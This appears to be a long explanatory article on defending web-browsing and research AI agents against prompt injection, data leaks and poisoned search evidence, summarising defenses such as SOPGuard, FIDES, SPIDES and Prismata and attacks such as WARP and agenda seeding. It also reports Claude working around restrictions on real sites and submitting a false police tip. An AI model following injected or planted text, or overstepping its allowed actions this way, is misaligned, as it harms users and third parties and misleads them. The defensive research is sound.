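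A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, checks each action before the browser carries it out. It receives a description of the action but none of the page's content, so an injection can't reach it directly. If the agent is researching laptops and proposes sending an email, the critic should reject the action because it doesn't serve the user's goal. A hijacked agent might still influence the critic if the description includes text the agent wrote. Chrome also prompts the user before the agent visits banking or medical sites, signs in anywhere or makes a purchase. Google's guidance for outside developers recommends limiting an agent to sites relevant to the task and checking its actions with a model that typically receives no untrusted content.

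The first version of Chrome's system was simpler than this design and tracked only the sites where the agent may write. That probably explains why Chrome's agent could read frames from other sites in the Washington test, which took place a month or two after Google published the design.

Origin sets suit errands better than research. When the agent wants to visit a new site, a version of the critic decides whether the site is relevant without seeing any pages. If a forum post leads the agent to the site of the laptop's hinge supplier, a strict critic would block the visit because it can't read the post that makes the site relevant. A research session could instead let the agent read any public site and write to none. Preventing leaks would then depend mostly on the check on addresses the agent composes.

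Wang and colleagues' defense, SOPGuard, lets the agent visit any site but tracks where its text came from:

1. When the agent reads a page, the software stores the text with a label for the page's origin.
2. When the agent produces something new, such as a summary, the model lists the stored texts it used, and the software copies their labels to the new text.
3. When the agent is about to type into a page, the software compares the text's labels with that page's origin.
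4. If any label differs, the software pauses and asks the user to approve.

In the second step, the model assigns the labels because attaching the label of every site visited so far, though simpler, would trigger a warning to the user almost every time the agent typed anything. The model's labels are fairly accurate. With GPT-5.4 and o3, they overlapped with those of human annotators by at least 95.5% on average, even with text from ten sites. However, the model has also read the hostile page and could be misled.

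In Wang and colleagues' main tests, SOPGuard let no violations through, had no detectable effect on task completion, and added 2% to 6% to the running time. Its main flaw is that it relies on site boundaries, which are a poor guide to what is private. Zverev and colleagues found that it asked for approval in all 25 runs of a harmless task that copied a product's name between sites, but never when an agent copied a private recovery email address into a public profile on the same site. SOPGuard also checks only what the agent types into pages, so a developer would need a separate check for data in the web addresses the agent requests.

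Filtering out hostile pages cannot replace these limits. When Wang and colleagues ran the WARD detector on real, clean pages from five sites, including Reddit and GitHub, it wrongly flagged 26% to 47% of them, compared with less than 1% in its developers' tests.

### Rules on web requests

An agent rarely needs every power the user has, even on a site where it may write. Rules about clicks can't express these limits well, because the effect of a click depends on what is on the screen. Agents also find ways around such rules. *ceLLMate* reports that an agent blocked from going directly to Hacker News searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result.

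They therefore put the rules on the requests that the browser sends to a site. An order reaches the shop as a request to a particular address, whichever button the agent clicks. Each site publishes an "agent sitemap" that matches such requests to actions, such as viewing the cart or placing an order. The site's developers or another trusted party write policies for those actions, for example allowing an order only below a set amount.

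A language model reads the user's request and chooses the fewest policies needed for the task. The user confirms them before the agent starts, and nothing on a page can change them afterwards. Anything no policy allows stays blocked. The software can also count requests, since an agent with a $50 limit could otherwise place two orders for $49.

In tests, three models chose exactly the right policies for 94% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of site. Their errors included choosing the wrong policy, as when a model confused a wish list with a shopping cart, and allowing more than the task needed. The sandbox blocked all 12 scripted GitLab attacks. Pages took 7% longer to load with 100 entries in the sitemap and 15% longer with 300, a small delay compared with the time the model spends on reasoning. The preparation is a bigger drawback, since the team wrote GitLab's 51 entries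 by hand and every other site would need its own.

The rules can't stop an agent from misusing an action they allow. If the agent is allowed to comment on GitLab, the sandbox doesn't check the comment's content. The user's request also has to name the site. The agent gets the policies it needs to "purchase a coffee maker on Amazon," but it gets no access at all if the request leaves out "on Amazon."

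Few research questions name the sites that contain the answer, so this system would leave a researcher unable to open anything. It suits the actor much better. The laptop buyer's actor has one shop to use, one order to place and $1,200 to spend, and such a policy would hold it to those limits even if a hostile report took complete control of it.

### Writing to real sites by accident

An agent can also do damage on the web when nobody is attacking it. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false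 tip* (2026).

The site marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic called the overall impact minimal. But the company took two months to detect and report the tip, a delay the police called unacceptable. The checks for hostile text would not have helped, because there was none. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes another safeguard, a classifier meant to detect when a model unexpectedly obtains internet access during a test. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, though like any classifier it can miss cases.

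A simpler limit for a research session is to have software block POST requests, which browsers use to send most forms, and allow GET requests, which they normally use to fetch pages. This would stop an agent from submitting most tips, comments and orders, whether it meant to or an attacker told it to. The agent would also lose access to databases whose search forms use POST, but that is a minor loss for an agent whose job is to read. A few badly designed sites would still let it change something with a GET request.

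## Can permissions tighten according to what the agent has read?

The restrictions described so far stay the same for a whole session. If the agent may write to the shop, it may do so both before and after it reads forty strangers' reviews, even though a malicious review could influence only what it writes afterwards. *Information-flow control* lets software distinguish these cases. It labels every piece of data by how trustworthy it is and who may read it, then allows or blocks each action according to the labels of the data that influenced it. Dorothy Denning published a mathematical model of the idea in 1976.

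### Two labels

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to AI agents. Its first label marks data as Trusted or Untrusted, depending on whether an attacker could have written it. The second lists the people or sites permitted to read the data.

When the agent combines data, the result gets the strictest label among its sources. A summary of one trusted and one untrusted page is labeled Untrusted. When the sources have lists of permitted readers, the software keeps only the names that appear on every list. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

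The software labels the agent's context, meaning everything the model has read in the session, in the same way. Nobody can reliably trace which sentences influenced a model's decision, so the software assumes they all did. One untrusted review therefore makes the whole context Untrusted, and reading more pages never reverses this.

Two rules then decide what the agent may do. Under the *trusted-action* rule, it may take a consequential action, such as placing an order, only if everything that influenced the decision is labelled Trusted. Under the *permitted-flow* rule, it may send data only if every recipient is permitted to read it. Ordinary code can check both rules by comparing labels, so rewording an injection doesn't help the attacker if the labels are right.

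### FIDES

Applied directly, these rules would stop an agent from doing much after it opened its first email. FIDES, the agent that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, delays this problem. When a tool returns data that would tighten the context's label, FIDES hides the data from the planner in a variable, as in the Dual LLM pattern, but leaves everything else visible.

The planner can pass a hidden variable on, have a quarantined reader answer a question about it, or open it and accept the stricter label. FIDES includes an answer's type in its label, so a developer can allow an action that depends on an untrusted "yes" but forbid one that depends on untrusted prose.

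The team tested FIDES on the AgentDojo benchmark with GPT-4o. They counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent and none against any agent that enforced the rules. The table shows how much the rules reduced task completion when there was no attack.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with the rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
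| FIDES, with the rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding data recovers part of the loss in every group of tasks except travel, where the rules permit most of the tools even after the agent has read untrusted data. GPT-4o also handled the variables clumsily, and with the stronger o1 model FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. But in the Slack tasks, which are the closest to web research, FIDES with GPT-4o still completed only about half as many as the ordinary agent without rules.

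The count of zero attacks depends on how an attack is defined. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successful attacks against FIDES, but the team dismissed them after inspection. Among the cases they excluded were attacks that altered text without changing the agent's actions or leaking anything. That is reasonable for an assistant that pays bills, but users of a research agent have to worry about altered reports.

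### How SPIDES labels a web page

FIDES works with tools that have one clear purpose and return data that software can label, for example by an email's sender. In a browser, a single shop page mixes the shop's own text with reviews and the buyer's address, and a single click may open a menu or delete an account. SPIDES, by Zverev and colleagues, adapts the two rules to the browser.

The user keeps a list of sites whose operators she trusts, and has accounts only on those sites. The software labels everything on all other sites Untrusted and Public, so unknown sites need no preparation. On a listed site, the operator adds labels to the page's code. A simplified, made-up product page might look like this:

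```html
<section data-ifc-integrity="trusted">
  <h2>X14 laptop, $1,150</h2>
  <p data-ifc-integrity="untrusted">Great keyboard.</p>
  <p data-ifc-readers="user, shop.example">12 Elm Street</p>
</section>
```

The heading takes its label from the section around it. The review is Untrusted, and only the user and the shop may read the address. Text with no label at all counts as Trusted and Public, so an operator who forgets to label the reviews leaves the agent exposed to them.

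The context starts as Trusted and Public. In the formulas below, I is the trust label and R is the set of permitted readers, which can contain the user and any number of sites.

```text
Hide an element if:  (I_context = Trusted and I_element = Untrusted)
                     or R_context is not a subset of R_element

Trusted action, P_T: I_context = Trusted
                     and every argument of the action is Trusted

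Permitted flow, P_F: the target site is in both R_context and R_arguments
```

An argument is anything the agent supplies with an action, such as the text it types into a box. If an action breaks a rule, the software asks the user for approval.

| Browser action | Rule |
|---|---|
| Reading the current page, waiting, switching tabs | Always allowed |
| Opening a page, clicking or submitting on a trusted site | P_T |
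| Opening a page, clicking or submitting on any other site | P_T or P_F |
| Filling in a field without submitting, on any site | P_T or P_F |
| Running code | Always blocked |

Clicks on trusted sites need the stricter rule because the user may be logged in there and the software can't predict what a click will do. The user has no account to misuse on other sites, so the rules there only have to prevent leaks.

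SOPGuard missed an attack in which a private message on a social network tells the agent to copy the user's recovery email address into her public profile. SPIDES prevented this leak in all 25 runs. P_F lets the agent type the address into the profile because both are on the same site. But saving the profile requires a click on a trusted site, and P_T blocks that click because the hostile message has already made the context Untrusted. This defense relies on typed text changing nothing until the agent submits it, so it would not help on a site that saves text as the agent types.

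### A research session under these rules

Suppose the laptop buyer has listed her usual shop as a trusted site, and the agent also wants to read repair forums that aren't on her list. What it may do next depends on what it has already read:

| What the agent has read | Context label | Visit another unknown site | Use the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only her request | Trusted, Public | Allowed | Allowed |
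| A repair forum | Untrusted, Public | Allowed | Needs approval |
| Her saved address | Trusted, user and shop only | Allowed | Allowed |
| The forum and her address | Untrusted, user and shop only | Needs approval | Needs approval |

After reading the first forum, the agent can research the hinge problem on any number of unknown sites. The trusted-action rule now fails everywhere, but the permitted-flow rule lets the agent continue because nothing in its context is private. "Use the shop" includes opening any of the shop's pages, so even checking a price there requires approval. Listing a site as trusted therefore makes it harder to visit in the middle of research.

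Once the agent has also read her address, an injection could make it send the address to a stranger's server. From then on, every visit to an unknown site needs approval, including a click on an ordinary link. This rule would apply to Ayush Paul's trick of spelling out a name through a sequence of links, if the software had labeled the name as private.

In the third row, SPIDES lets the agent visit an unknown site with her address in its context because no attacker has influenced the decision. It doesn't protect her from the agent's own carelessness. If the lawyer's agent reads her client's file and then writes revealing search queries, the first queries go out without approval because the context is still Trusted.

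The user's request also counts as Public, so the rules don't protect anything in it. To protect the takeover plan, the lawyer would have to put it in a separate document with its own label.

How often the agent needs approval depends on the order of its work. If it looks up the buyer's address before starting its research, it will need approval for almost every page after the first unknown one. If it researches first, it can browse freely, but each click at the shop will then need approval. The buyer can avoid both problems by opening a new session for the purchase and typing in the name of the laptop herself, since that session starts with a Trusted context.

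The agent can also avoid tainting its context by leaving the forum's text hidden and having a quarantined reader summarize it for the user. But then the agent can't learn the hinge supplier's name, so it can't decide to investigate the supplier. To change the direction of its research based on what the text says, the agent has to open it, and its context is Untrusted from then on.

If the research session has no logins, no trusted sites and no private data, P_F always holds and the agent never has to ask. SPIDES then adds little to an ordinary sandbox beyond blocking code. It also lets the agent submit forms on untrusted sites, so it would not have stopped the false tip to the Philadelphia police if their site was not on the trusted list.

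### The MicroNet test

To test these rules, Zverev and colleagues built MicroNet, a closed network of 28 simulated sites with 470 pages, including a shop, a social network and a search engine. They put 16 sites on the user's trusted list and labeled them by hand. MicroNet has 56 ordinary tasks, 22 of which require moving data between sites.

MicroNet also has 56 attacks. Half are meant to make the agent take an unauthorized action, and half are meant to leak private data. The attacks come from user posts (29), embedded frames (16) and sites that the attacker runs (11). In 50 of them the attacker plants an instruction, and in the other six the attacker plants only data that the agent uses to choose an action.

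The team assumed a worst-case attacker. Whenever an injected instruction reached the main model, the test software replaced the model's next actions with a fixed sequence that carried out the attacker's goal. The table gives the range of attack success rates across five models, two from OpenAI and three from Anthropic.

| Defense | All 56 attacks | 50 with instructions | 6 with planted data |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
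| SOPGuard | 53.2–73.2% | 54.8–77.2% | 30.0–50.0% |
| Untrusted Content Masking | 4.6–6.8% | 0% | 43.3–63.3% |
| SPIDES | 0% | 0% | 0% |

SOPGuard watches only for data moving between sites, so it misses leaks within one site and harmful actions that move no data.

Masking had scored 0% in its developers' own test, and the last two columns show why its result here differs. All 12 attacker goals in that test depended on the agent obeying an instruction. Masking also scored 0% on MicroNet's instruction attacks. All of its failures came from the six data attacks, where a false but correctly typed answer led the agent to take the wrong action. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* acknowledges this weakness and suggests adding rules on actions or asking the user to confirm them.

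Six attacks are too few to show how often planted data would defeat masking in general. The test was also milder than the worst case, because the team planted data but didn't alter the models' answers, since they couldn't predict which questions the agent would ask the quarantined reader.

SPIDES stops such attacks because reading an untrusted answer changes the context's label. The agent can learn that a review's answer is "yes", but it then needs approval to act on a trusted site. A stricter version of masking, which never shows the reader's answers to the agent, also blocked all 56 attacks.

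SPIDES completed 67.1% to 86.1% of the ordinary tasks, depending on the model. The figures below are rounded totals calculated from the published results for two kinds of task.

| Model | No defense | SPIDES | Masking |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91% | 86% | 68% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88% | 77% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89% | 82% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% | 69% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58% | 67% | 49% |

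Opus 5.5 did better with SPIDES because SPIDES kept passwords and phishing messages out of the model's context, where they had triggered Anthropic's own safety filters and blocked some tasks. The three models that did best without a defense lost 5 to 11 points with SPIDES. It also roughly doubled the cost per task, from $0.17–$0.66 to $0.37–$1.42.

### Approvals and the people who give them

These results assume a user who never makes a mistake. In the ordinary tasks, the simulated user approved every request. In the attacks, it refused every request that the attacker had influenced, and GPT-5.6 Sol judged the doubtful cases. The 0% therefore means that no attack succeeded without the user's approval. If a real user approved the click that saves her recovery email address to her public profile, SPIDES would allow it.

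SPIDES required an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard. SOPGuard requires fewer largely because it does not guard against many of the dangers. When Zverev and colleagues added approvals to make every defense equally strict, SPIDES completed more tasks than SOPGuard or masking with every model, up to a limit of eight approvals per task. However, the tasks were short, and a research task that keeps returning to trusted sites could require far more approvals.

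Frequent requests lead to approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of permission requests. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless.

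In a more worrying test, Anthropic's testers caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), according to the software website Hyrax. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was arguing for the classifier, and a programmer's command line is harder to judge than a web purchase, but the decline within a session is consistent with fatigue.

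People without a software background did better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), though not well enough to support a guarantee. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action let through 40.3% of those seven on average. Excluding a phone call to the airport, which most people probably found helpful, they still let through about a third, including reading private messages and buying a $25 lounge pass.

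No attacker took part, so the assistant overstepped on its own, and no real money was at stake. The session took about 11 minutes, too short to show much fatigue. A hijacked agent would have a harmful request to hide, and that request would often come after many harmless ones.

Letting people set rules in advance didn't help. Another 35 participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money, and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They approved 66.8% of the unauthorized actions that the software asked them about. Their overall rate of blocking unauthorized actions was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people who reviewed each action individually. Yan added some participants to this group after the random assignment had ended, so the size of the gap is less certain than it would be in a fully randomized experiment.

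*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit or pressure to finish the work rather than trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had approved actions automatically. In 31, the request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files.

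A careful user can still lack the information she needs. From the prompt *"Allow a click on shop.example?"*, the laptop buyer can't tell whether the agent is comparing prices or following instructions in a hostile review. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action may not contain the information needed to judge it. Labels could supply some of that information, because the software can identify the site that made the context Untrusted and display its name. No published test appears to show whether this would improve people's decisions.

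### Asking less often

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reviews ways to reduce the number of approval requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Code made 84% fewer requests when it ran commands in a sandbox and didn't ask about those that stayed inside it. Other agents ask the user to approve a whole plan instead of each step. This may suit people better, since Hyrax reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only about 3% of individual requests.

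*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* describes Prudentia, an agent that extends FIDES. Its planner has access to the labels and rules, so it can look for a way to do the task without breaking the rules. If it needs to read untrusted text, it can also ask the user to *endorse* the text, which changes its label to Trusted. An email with ten jobs in it would need one endorsement, while FIDES would need approval for each job.

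With OpenAI's o4-mini on AgentDojo, this reduced total approvals from 36.8 to 19.2, while task completion fell from 75.7% to 73.2%. The baseline for both FIDES and Prudentia should be an agent that asks for approval before every consequential action, as many commercial agents do. With o3-mini, that agent needed 48.2 approvals and FIDES needed 18.8.

Endorsement is riskier on the open web than in a mailbox. A person can check a short list of jobs, but a forum thread may run to hundreds of posts. One careless endorsement would remove the trusted-action rule's protection against anything in that thread. The software would also have to show the user the extracted text, because someone looking at the page itself would miss most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues collected.

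The remaining alternative is to have a model approve actions instead of the user. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that commercial agents often offer only these two options, and that users may have little or no control over the model's decisions. Anthropic's classifier caught far more dangerous commands than the testers did, but it is still a filter, and adaptive attacks have beaten filters that scored better. Replacing the user with a filter would reduce SPIDES's guarantee to a success rate.

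### Prismata and missing labels

SPIDES also depends on site operators to label their pages, and few do. Its developers compare the work to adding accessibility information, which many sites already provide. Until operators label their pages, listing a shop as trusted would also make all its unlabeled reviews Trusted.

Villa, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Prismata*, describe a defense that works out the labels itself. It protects the labeling model from injections by showing it only small parts of the page:

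1. For each button, link or field, a model sees the user's task and the chain of page elements that contains it, and decides whether the task needs it. A review elsewhere on the page isn't in that chain.
2. A second check works down the page one layer at a time. If it finds a heading such as "Reviews", it labels everything below as user content before any model reads it.
3. The software gives each element the lower of the two permissions. It removes content the task doesn't need and makes necessary reviews read-only.

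This works only if strangers' text rarely appears in the chain above a button. In a sample of 5,664 real pages, the team identified 90,408 pieces of untrusted content. Only 1,086 (1.2%) contained something the agent could click or fill in, and all but 94 of those came after a warning sign such as a heading. Language models did much of the labeling, so the counts are approximate.

Prismata's main test used GPT-5.4-mini and three kinds of hostile pop-up on simulated websites. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked or filled in something the attacker had planted.

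| Pop-up | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, Prismata | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, Prismata |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Offers a shortcut | 63.9% | 2.1% | 11.2% | 24.4% |
| Says the task is finished | 92.5% | 0% | 2.3% | 24.8% |
| Says to ignore instructions | 100% | 0% | 0% | 19.9% |
| None | – | – | 29.9% | 26.6% |

On average, attack success fell from 85.5% to 0.7%, and task completion under attack rose from 4.5% to 23.0%. Without an attack, task completion fell by only 3.3 points, though it was already low. Adaptive versions of the three attacks failed every time, but each was tested on only 20 tasks, so each attack's true success rate could still be as high as about 14%.

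These figures can't be compared directly with those for SPIDES, because MicroNet's attacker took over the model whenever an instruction reached it, while Prismata's attacker had to get a real model to follow the instruction. Prismata gives no guarantee, since a wrong label can leave a dangerous button available. Its advantage is that a user could run it on today's websites without having to approve anything.

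Prismata's extra model calls raised the cost of 20 tasks from $1.11 to $1.62, even though it reused many labels from similar pages. Without that reuse, the total would have been about $4.55. A research agent that visits a hundred sites once each could reuse fewer labels, so its costs would probably be closer to the higher figure.

It also suits familiar sites better than unknown ones, because Villa and colleagues assume that the site's developer is honest. On an attacker's own page, the headings and menus are as untrustworthy as the reviews. Prismata doesn't track who may read private data either. Its checks apply to elements on the page, so a developer would still need to separately check addresses the agent composes.

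SPIDES handles unknown sites without labels by treating everything on them as untrusted. It needs labels for the smaller number of sites where the user has accounts, and those are the sites where Prismata's assumption of an honest developer is most reasonable. A combined system could use Prismata to infer which text is Untrusted, but the operator or the user would still have to mark what is private. No one appears to have published a test of this combination.

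## What if a page misleads without giving any instructions?

Suppose a laptop maker's page claims that a laboratory opened and closed the X14's hinge 50,000 times without a failure, but no such test took place. The page contains no instructions, so an injection detector has nothing to find. If a planner uses its quarantined reader to check whether the hinge is durable, the reader will return "yes", which accurately reflects the page. Information-flow control would mark that answer Untrusted and restrict what the agent could do next, but not what it writes in its report, so the buyer would still read that the hinge is durable.

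Isolation and permission limits can't stop a page from misleading an agent, because the user wants the agent to read untrusted pages and draw conclusions from them. An agent that believed no untrusted pages would have nothing to report, so it has to decide which pages to believe.

Current models are much better at ignoring commands than at discounting false evidence. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 44 requests for recommendations in health, finance, law and consumer technology. They replaced one to three of the top search results with the attacker's pages, and counted an attack as successful when the final answer recommended the attacker's choice.

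| What the attacker planted | Average success |
|---|---:|
| Hidden instruction to the agent | 0.3% |
| False search summary of a neutral page | 1.2% |
| Hidden false evidence | 2.4% |
| One page posing as an institution | 14.2% |
| Three apparently unrelated pages that agree | 24.8% |
| An authority, a review citing it, and a forum post citing both | 37.2% |

The average success rate across all six attacks ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. Whatever makes Claude resistant may also make it less useful. In a separate test without an attack, the team asked Claude about add-ons for OpenClaw, a real agent program. It gave no useful answer to any of the ten questions, and in eight it rejected the program or its add-ons as fabricated or unsafe. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten sensibly, but when three false pages promoted an invented add-on, it told the user how to install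 the add-on every time.

Businesses have a commercial motive to influence these answers. *GEO* (2023) introduced the term "generative engine optimization" for rewriting pages to make AI search engines feature them more, and found that techniques such as adding statistics and quotations could raise a source's visibility by up to 40%. Much of this is honest marketing, but the same techniques work for false claims. *GEOHunter* (2026) traces articles from one coordinated operation into the answers of AI search engines, and notes that such operators can publish on platforms the engines already trust.

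### One planted page

*SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested the simplest case, a single bad website among good ones. The team used a language model to write 300 test cases, 60 for each of five risks, including misinformation, advertising and injected instructions. Each case paired a harmless question with an unreliable website, which the team added after five real search results. The site appeared only in the agent's first search, so results from any later searches could contradict it.

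The team tested 17 models, each in up to three kinds of software. GPT-4.1-mini gave the unsafe answer 90.5% of the time in a program that searched once and answered, and 57.4% of the time in one that planned several rounds of research. Across the models tested in the second program, misinformation succeeded about 57% of the time on average, and injected instructions about 10%.

These rates are high partly because the team kept only cases that had already fooled a small model, Qwen3-8B, and the models date from 2025. The gap between misinformation and injection is more informative than either rate. Users would also have little warning, since an automated judge found the answers about as helpful with the bad site as without it.

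Attacks on GPT-4.1-mini succeeded less often when it was forced to search more. The attack success rate was 49.9% with three required searches and 36.7% with nine. When the model could decide how many searches to make, it often stopped early, and the rate stayed at about 74% however many it was allowed.

A warning in the prompt made little difference. When GPT-4.1-mini checked each result first, bad sites misled the agent about half as often, although the check caught only 44% of them. As with injections, a model can recognize some bad pages when asked to look for them, but still trust similar pages while researching.

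Low-quality sites are also far more common in search results than injected instructions are on the web. Dong and colleagues found that 4.3% of 8,933 highly ranked results came from content farms or similar sites. An agent that reads a hundred results per task would encounter about four such sites, though most are probably just carelessly made.

### A sentence added to a trusted page

A new website can't mislead anyone until it appears in search results, so an attacker can instead comment on a page that already ranks well. According to *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (2026), pages that anyone can write on are the easiest place to plant fake reviews, since search engines return them based on the reputation of the site that hosts them.

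*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) measured how often research agents rely on user-generated pages. Three open-source agents were given 176 questions on 11 topics. Between 17% and 23% of the URLs they retrieved were on sites such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, and the same few pages recurred across questions. One agent retrieved the same video for 11 different product-comparison questions. An attacker can therefore choose a page to target without knowing how anyone will phrase a question.

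Their attack, WARP, adds about 13 words to one of these recurring pages, recommending an invented product or business. The team changed only the search summaries the agents received, not the live web.

| Agent | Retrieved the altered page | Cited it | Named the invented product |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| STORM | 76.2% | 55.2% | 37.1% |
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 60.6% | 30.7% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 34.4% | 21.7% |

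False text still misled agents when it was surrounded by a lot of honest text. In another test, the team added about 130 words of false text to the end of full Reddit threads, and this addition made up at most 4% of what the agent retrieved. Agents that retrieved an altered thread still named the invented product in 30% to 53% of reports.

All three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, which is now an old model, and the team didn't test how long a planted comment would survive moderation. They also couldn't attack commercial agents without polluting the live web. Those agents probably differ a lot in their exposure, since user-written pages supplied 12.1% of the citations from Gemini Deep Research but only three of 748 from OpenAI's agent. Still, after an early draft appeared, moderators of online communities about medical supplements reported similar attempts. When the team simulated the attack on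 460 questions about supplements, 10% of the resulting reports named a compound that doesn't exist.

One defense is to block sites where anyone can post. This reduced Co-STORM's average number of sources from 12.5 to 10.2 and its quality score only slightly, from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. But an automated judge gave those scores for qualities such as coverage and depth, so they don't show whether a report on a laptop missed a failing hinge because the only thread about it was on a blocked forum.

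Filters did worse. One common type removes text to which a language model assigns a low probability, but the planted sentences were more fluent than real people's comments, so it would have removed the real comments first. *GEO-Flag* (2026) tests detectors trained to recognize text optimized for AI search. Five of them caught all 28 fully rewritten pages but only 31% to 65% of 26 lightly edited ones. Honest companies optimize their pages too, so even a correct detection doesn't show that a page is false.

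### Pages that seem to confirm one another

An attacker can also supply the second source that a careful researcher would use to check a surprising claim. When Chen and colleagues showed Gemini 3 Flash one false page, the attack succeeded 39% of the time. The rate rose to 55% with two distinct pages supporting the same choice, and to 77% with three. Repeating a single page or changing its position in the results made almost no difference. The model gave weight to apparent agreement among sources without establishing that they were independent.

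In March 2026, an investigative television programme in China invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and spread fake expert reviews, rankings and testimonials online. Several chatbots then listed the tracker among their top recommendations.

*Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the incident and measures the effect under controlled conditions. Its benchmark, HAE-GEO, keeps a false claim the same and changes how well supported it looks. At the first level, a personal post simply asserts the claim. At the second, the claim appears in an ordinary-looking guide or review. The third adds ratings, certificates, reports and customer feedback. Each level adds 770 false pages to the same 72,039 real ones.

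Ten models answered 120 shopping questions at each level, with up to ten rounds of searching and reading. The table shows how often an agent that had seen an invented brand endorsed it, even weakly. In the "warning" rows, agents also received a prompt about unreliable sources. The averages are calculated from the ten models' results.

| Model | Bare claim | In a guide or review | With apparent evidence |
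|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average of ten models | 43% | 48% | 51% |
| Average, with warning | 29% | 36% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% | 38.6% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with warning | 17.2% | 19.6% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | 47.6% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with warning | 33.3% | 49.2% | 42.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 37.5% | 32.3% | 35.9% |
| Kimi-K3, with warning | 10.9% | 24.2% | 18.8% |

The warning helped Kimi-K3 and Claude a great deal but barely helped GPT-5.6 Sol. It raised token use by 24.5% on average and made all ten models' answers slightly less useful. Letting a model reason before it answered also helped. With the warning, reasoning lowered the rate from 30.1% to 21.3% for Kimi-K3 and from 43.3% to 23.5% for Qwen3.8-27B.

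The warning also raised the share of runs in which the agent looked for and read independent evidence about the brand, from about 2% to 17%. Bi and colleagues conclude that this checking rarely leads an agent to correct itself, but their figures point to a narrower problem, which is that agents seldom go back to check something they have already accepted. An agent visibly accepted the brand and then found independent evidence in only 23 of the runs with a warning, and it dropped the brand in 17 of those. Checking seems to work when it happens, although 23 runs are too few for a reliable rate.

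### Changing what counts as good

An attacker can also change the basis for comparing competing products while leaving the facts about them alone. *Security of Deep Research Agents* calls this *agenda seeding* and tests it in 3,520 simulated research runs.

The team chose 20 product categories, such as portable power stations and robot vacuums, and invented five products for each. They scored every product on four buying criteria. In each category, one product led on three of the four, which made it the correct recommendation. The attacker wanted to promote the third-best product. A language model wrote 18 harmless pages for each category, including reviews, forum threads and buying guides. To simulate thinly covered topics, the team kept only six of the 18.

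The agent made three initial searches, took notes, and chose follow-up searches, for three rounds in all. It then wrote a report that ranked the products and named a top pick. The team ran it on Qwen3.8-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3, and compared three attacks. Each attack used three new pages on three new sites, and the attacker never knew what the agent would search for.

- Promotion: all three pages claim that the attacker's product is the best overall, with statistics and expert quotations.
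- Promotion with injection: the same pages also tell AI assistants to make the product their top pick.
- Agenda seeding: a buying guide agrees with other reviewers about the best products, but says that most of them overlook an important measure, which the attacker has invented. Two pages on other sites explain the measure and report that the attacker's product is far ahead on it.

For power stations, the invented measure was a "Transient Load Stability Index". The guide never mentioned the product it helped promote. Each row below gives results from 100 runs per level of coverage.

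| Attack | Attacker's product picked, well-covered topics | Correct pick, well-covered topics | Attacker's product picked, thinly covered topics | Correct pick, thinly covered topics |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Promotion | 0% | 98% | 6% | 93% |
| Promotion with injection | 5% | 94% | 1% | 98% |
| Agenda seeding | 16% | 80% | 28% | 64% |

The agents read the promotional pages in every run and nearly always cited them, but sided with the many sources that disagreed. No honest page mentioned the invented index, so nothing contradicted the attacker's test results. Almost every report mentioned the index. The agents also helped the attack by searching for the index by name, in 72% of runs on well-covered topics and 88% on thinly covered ones.

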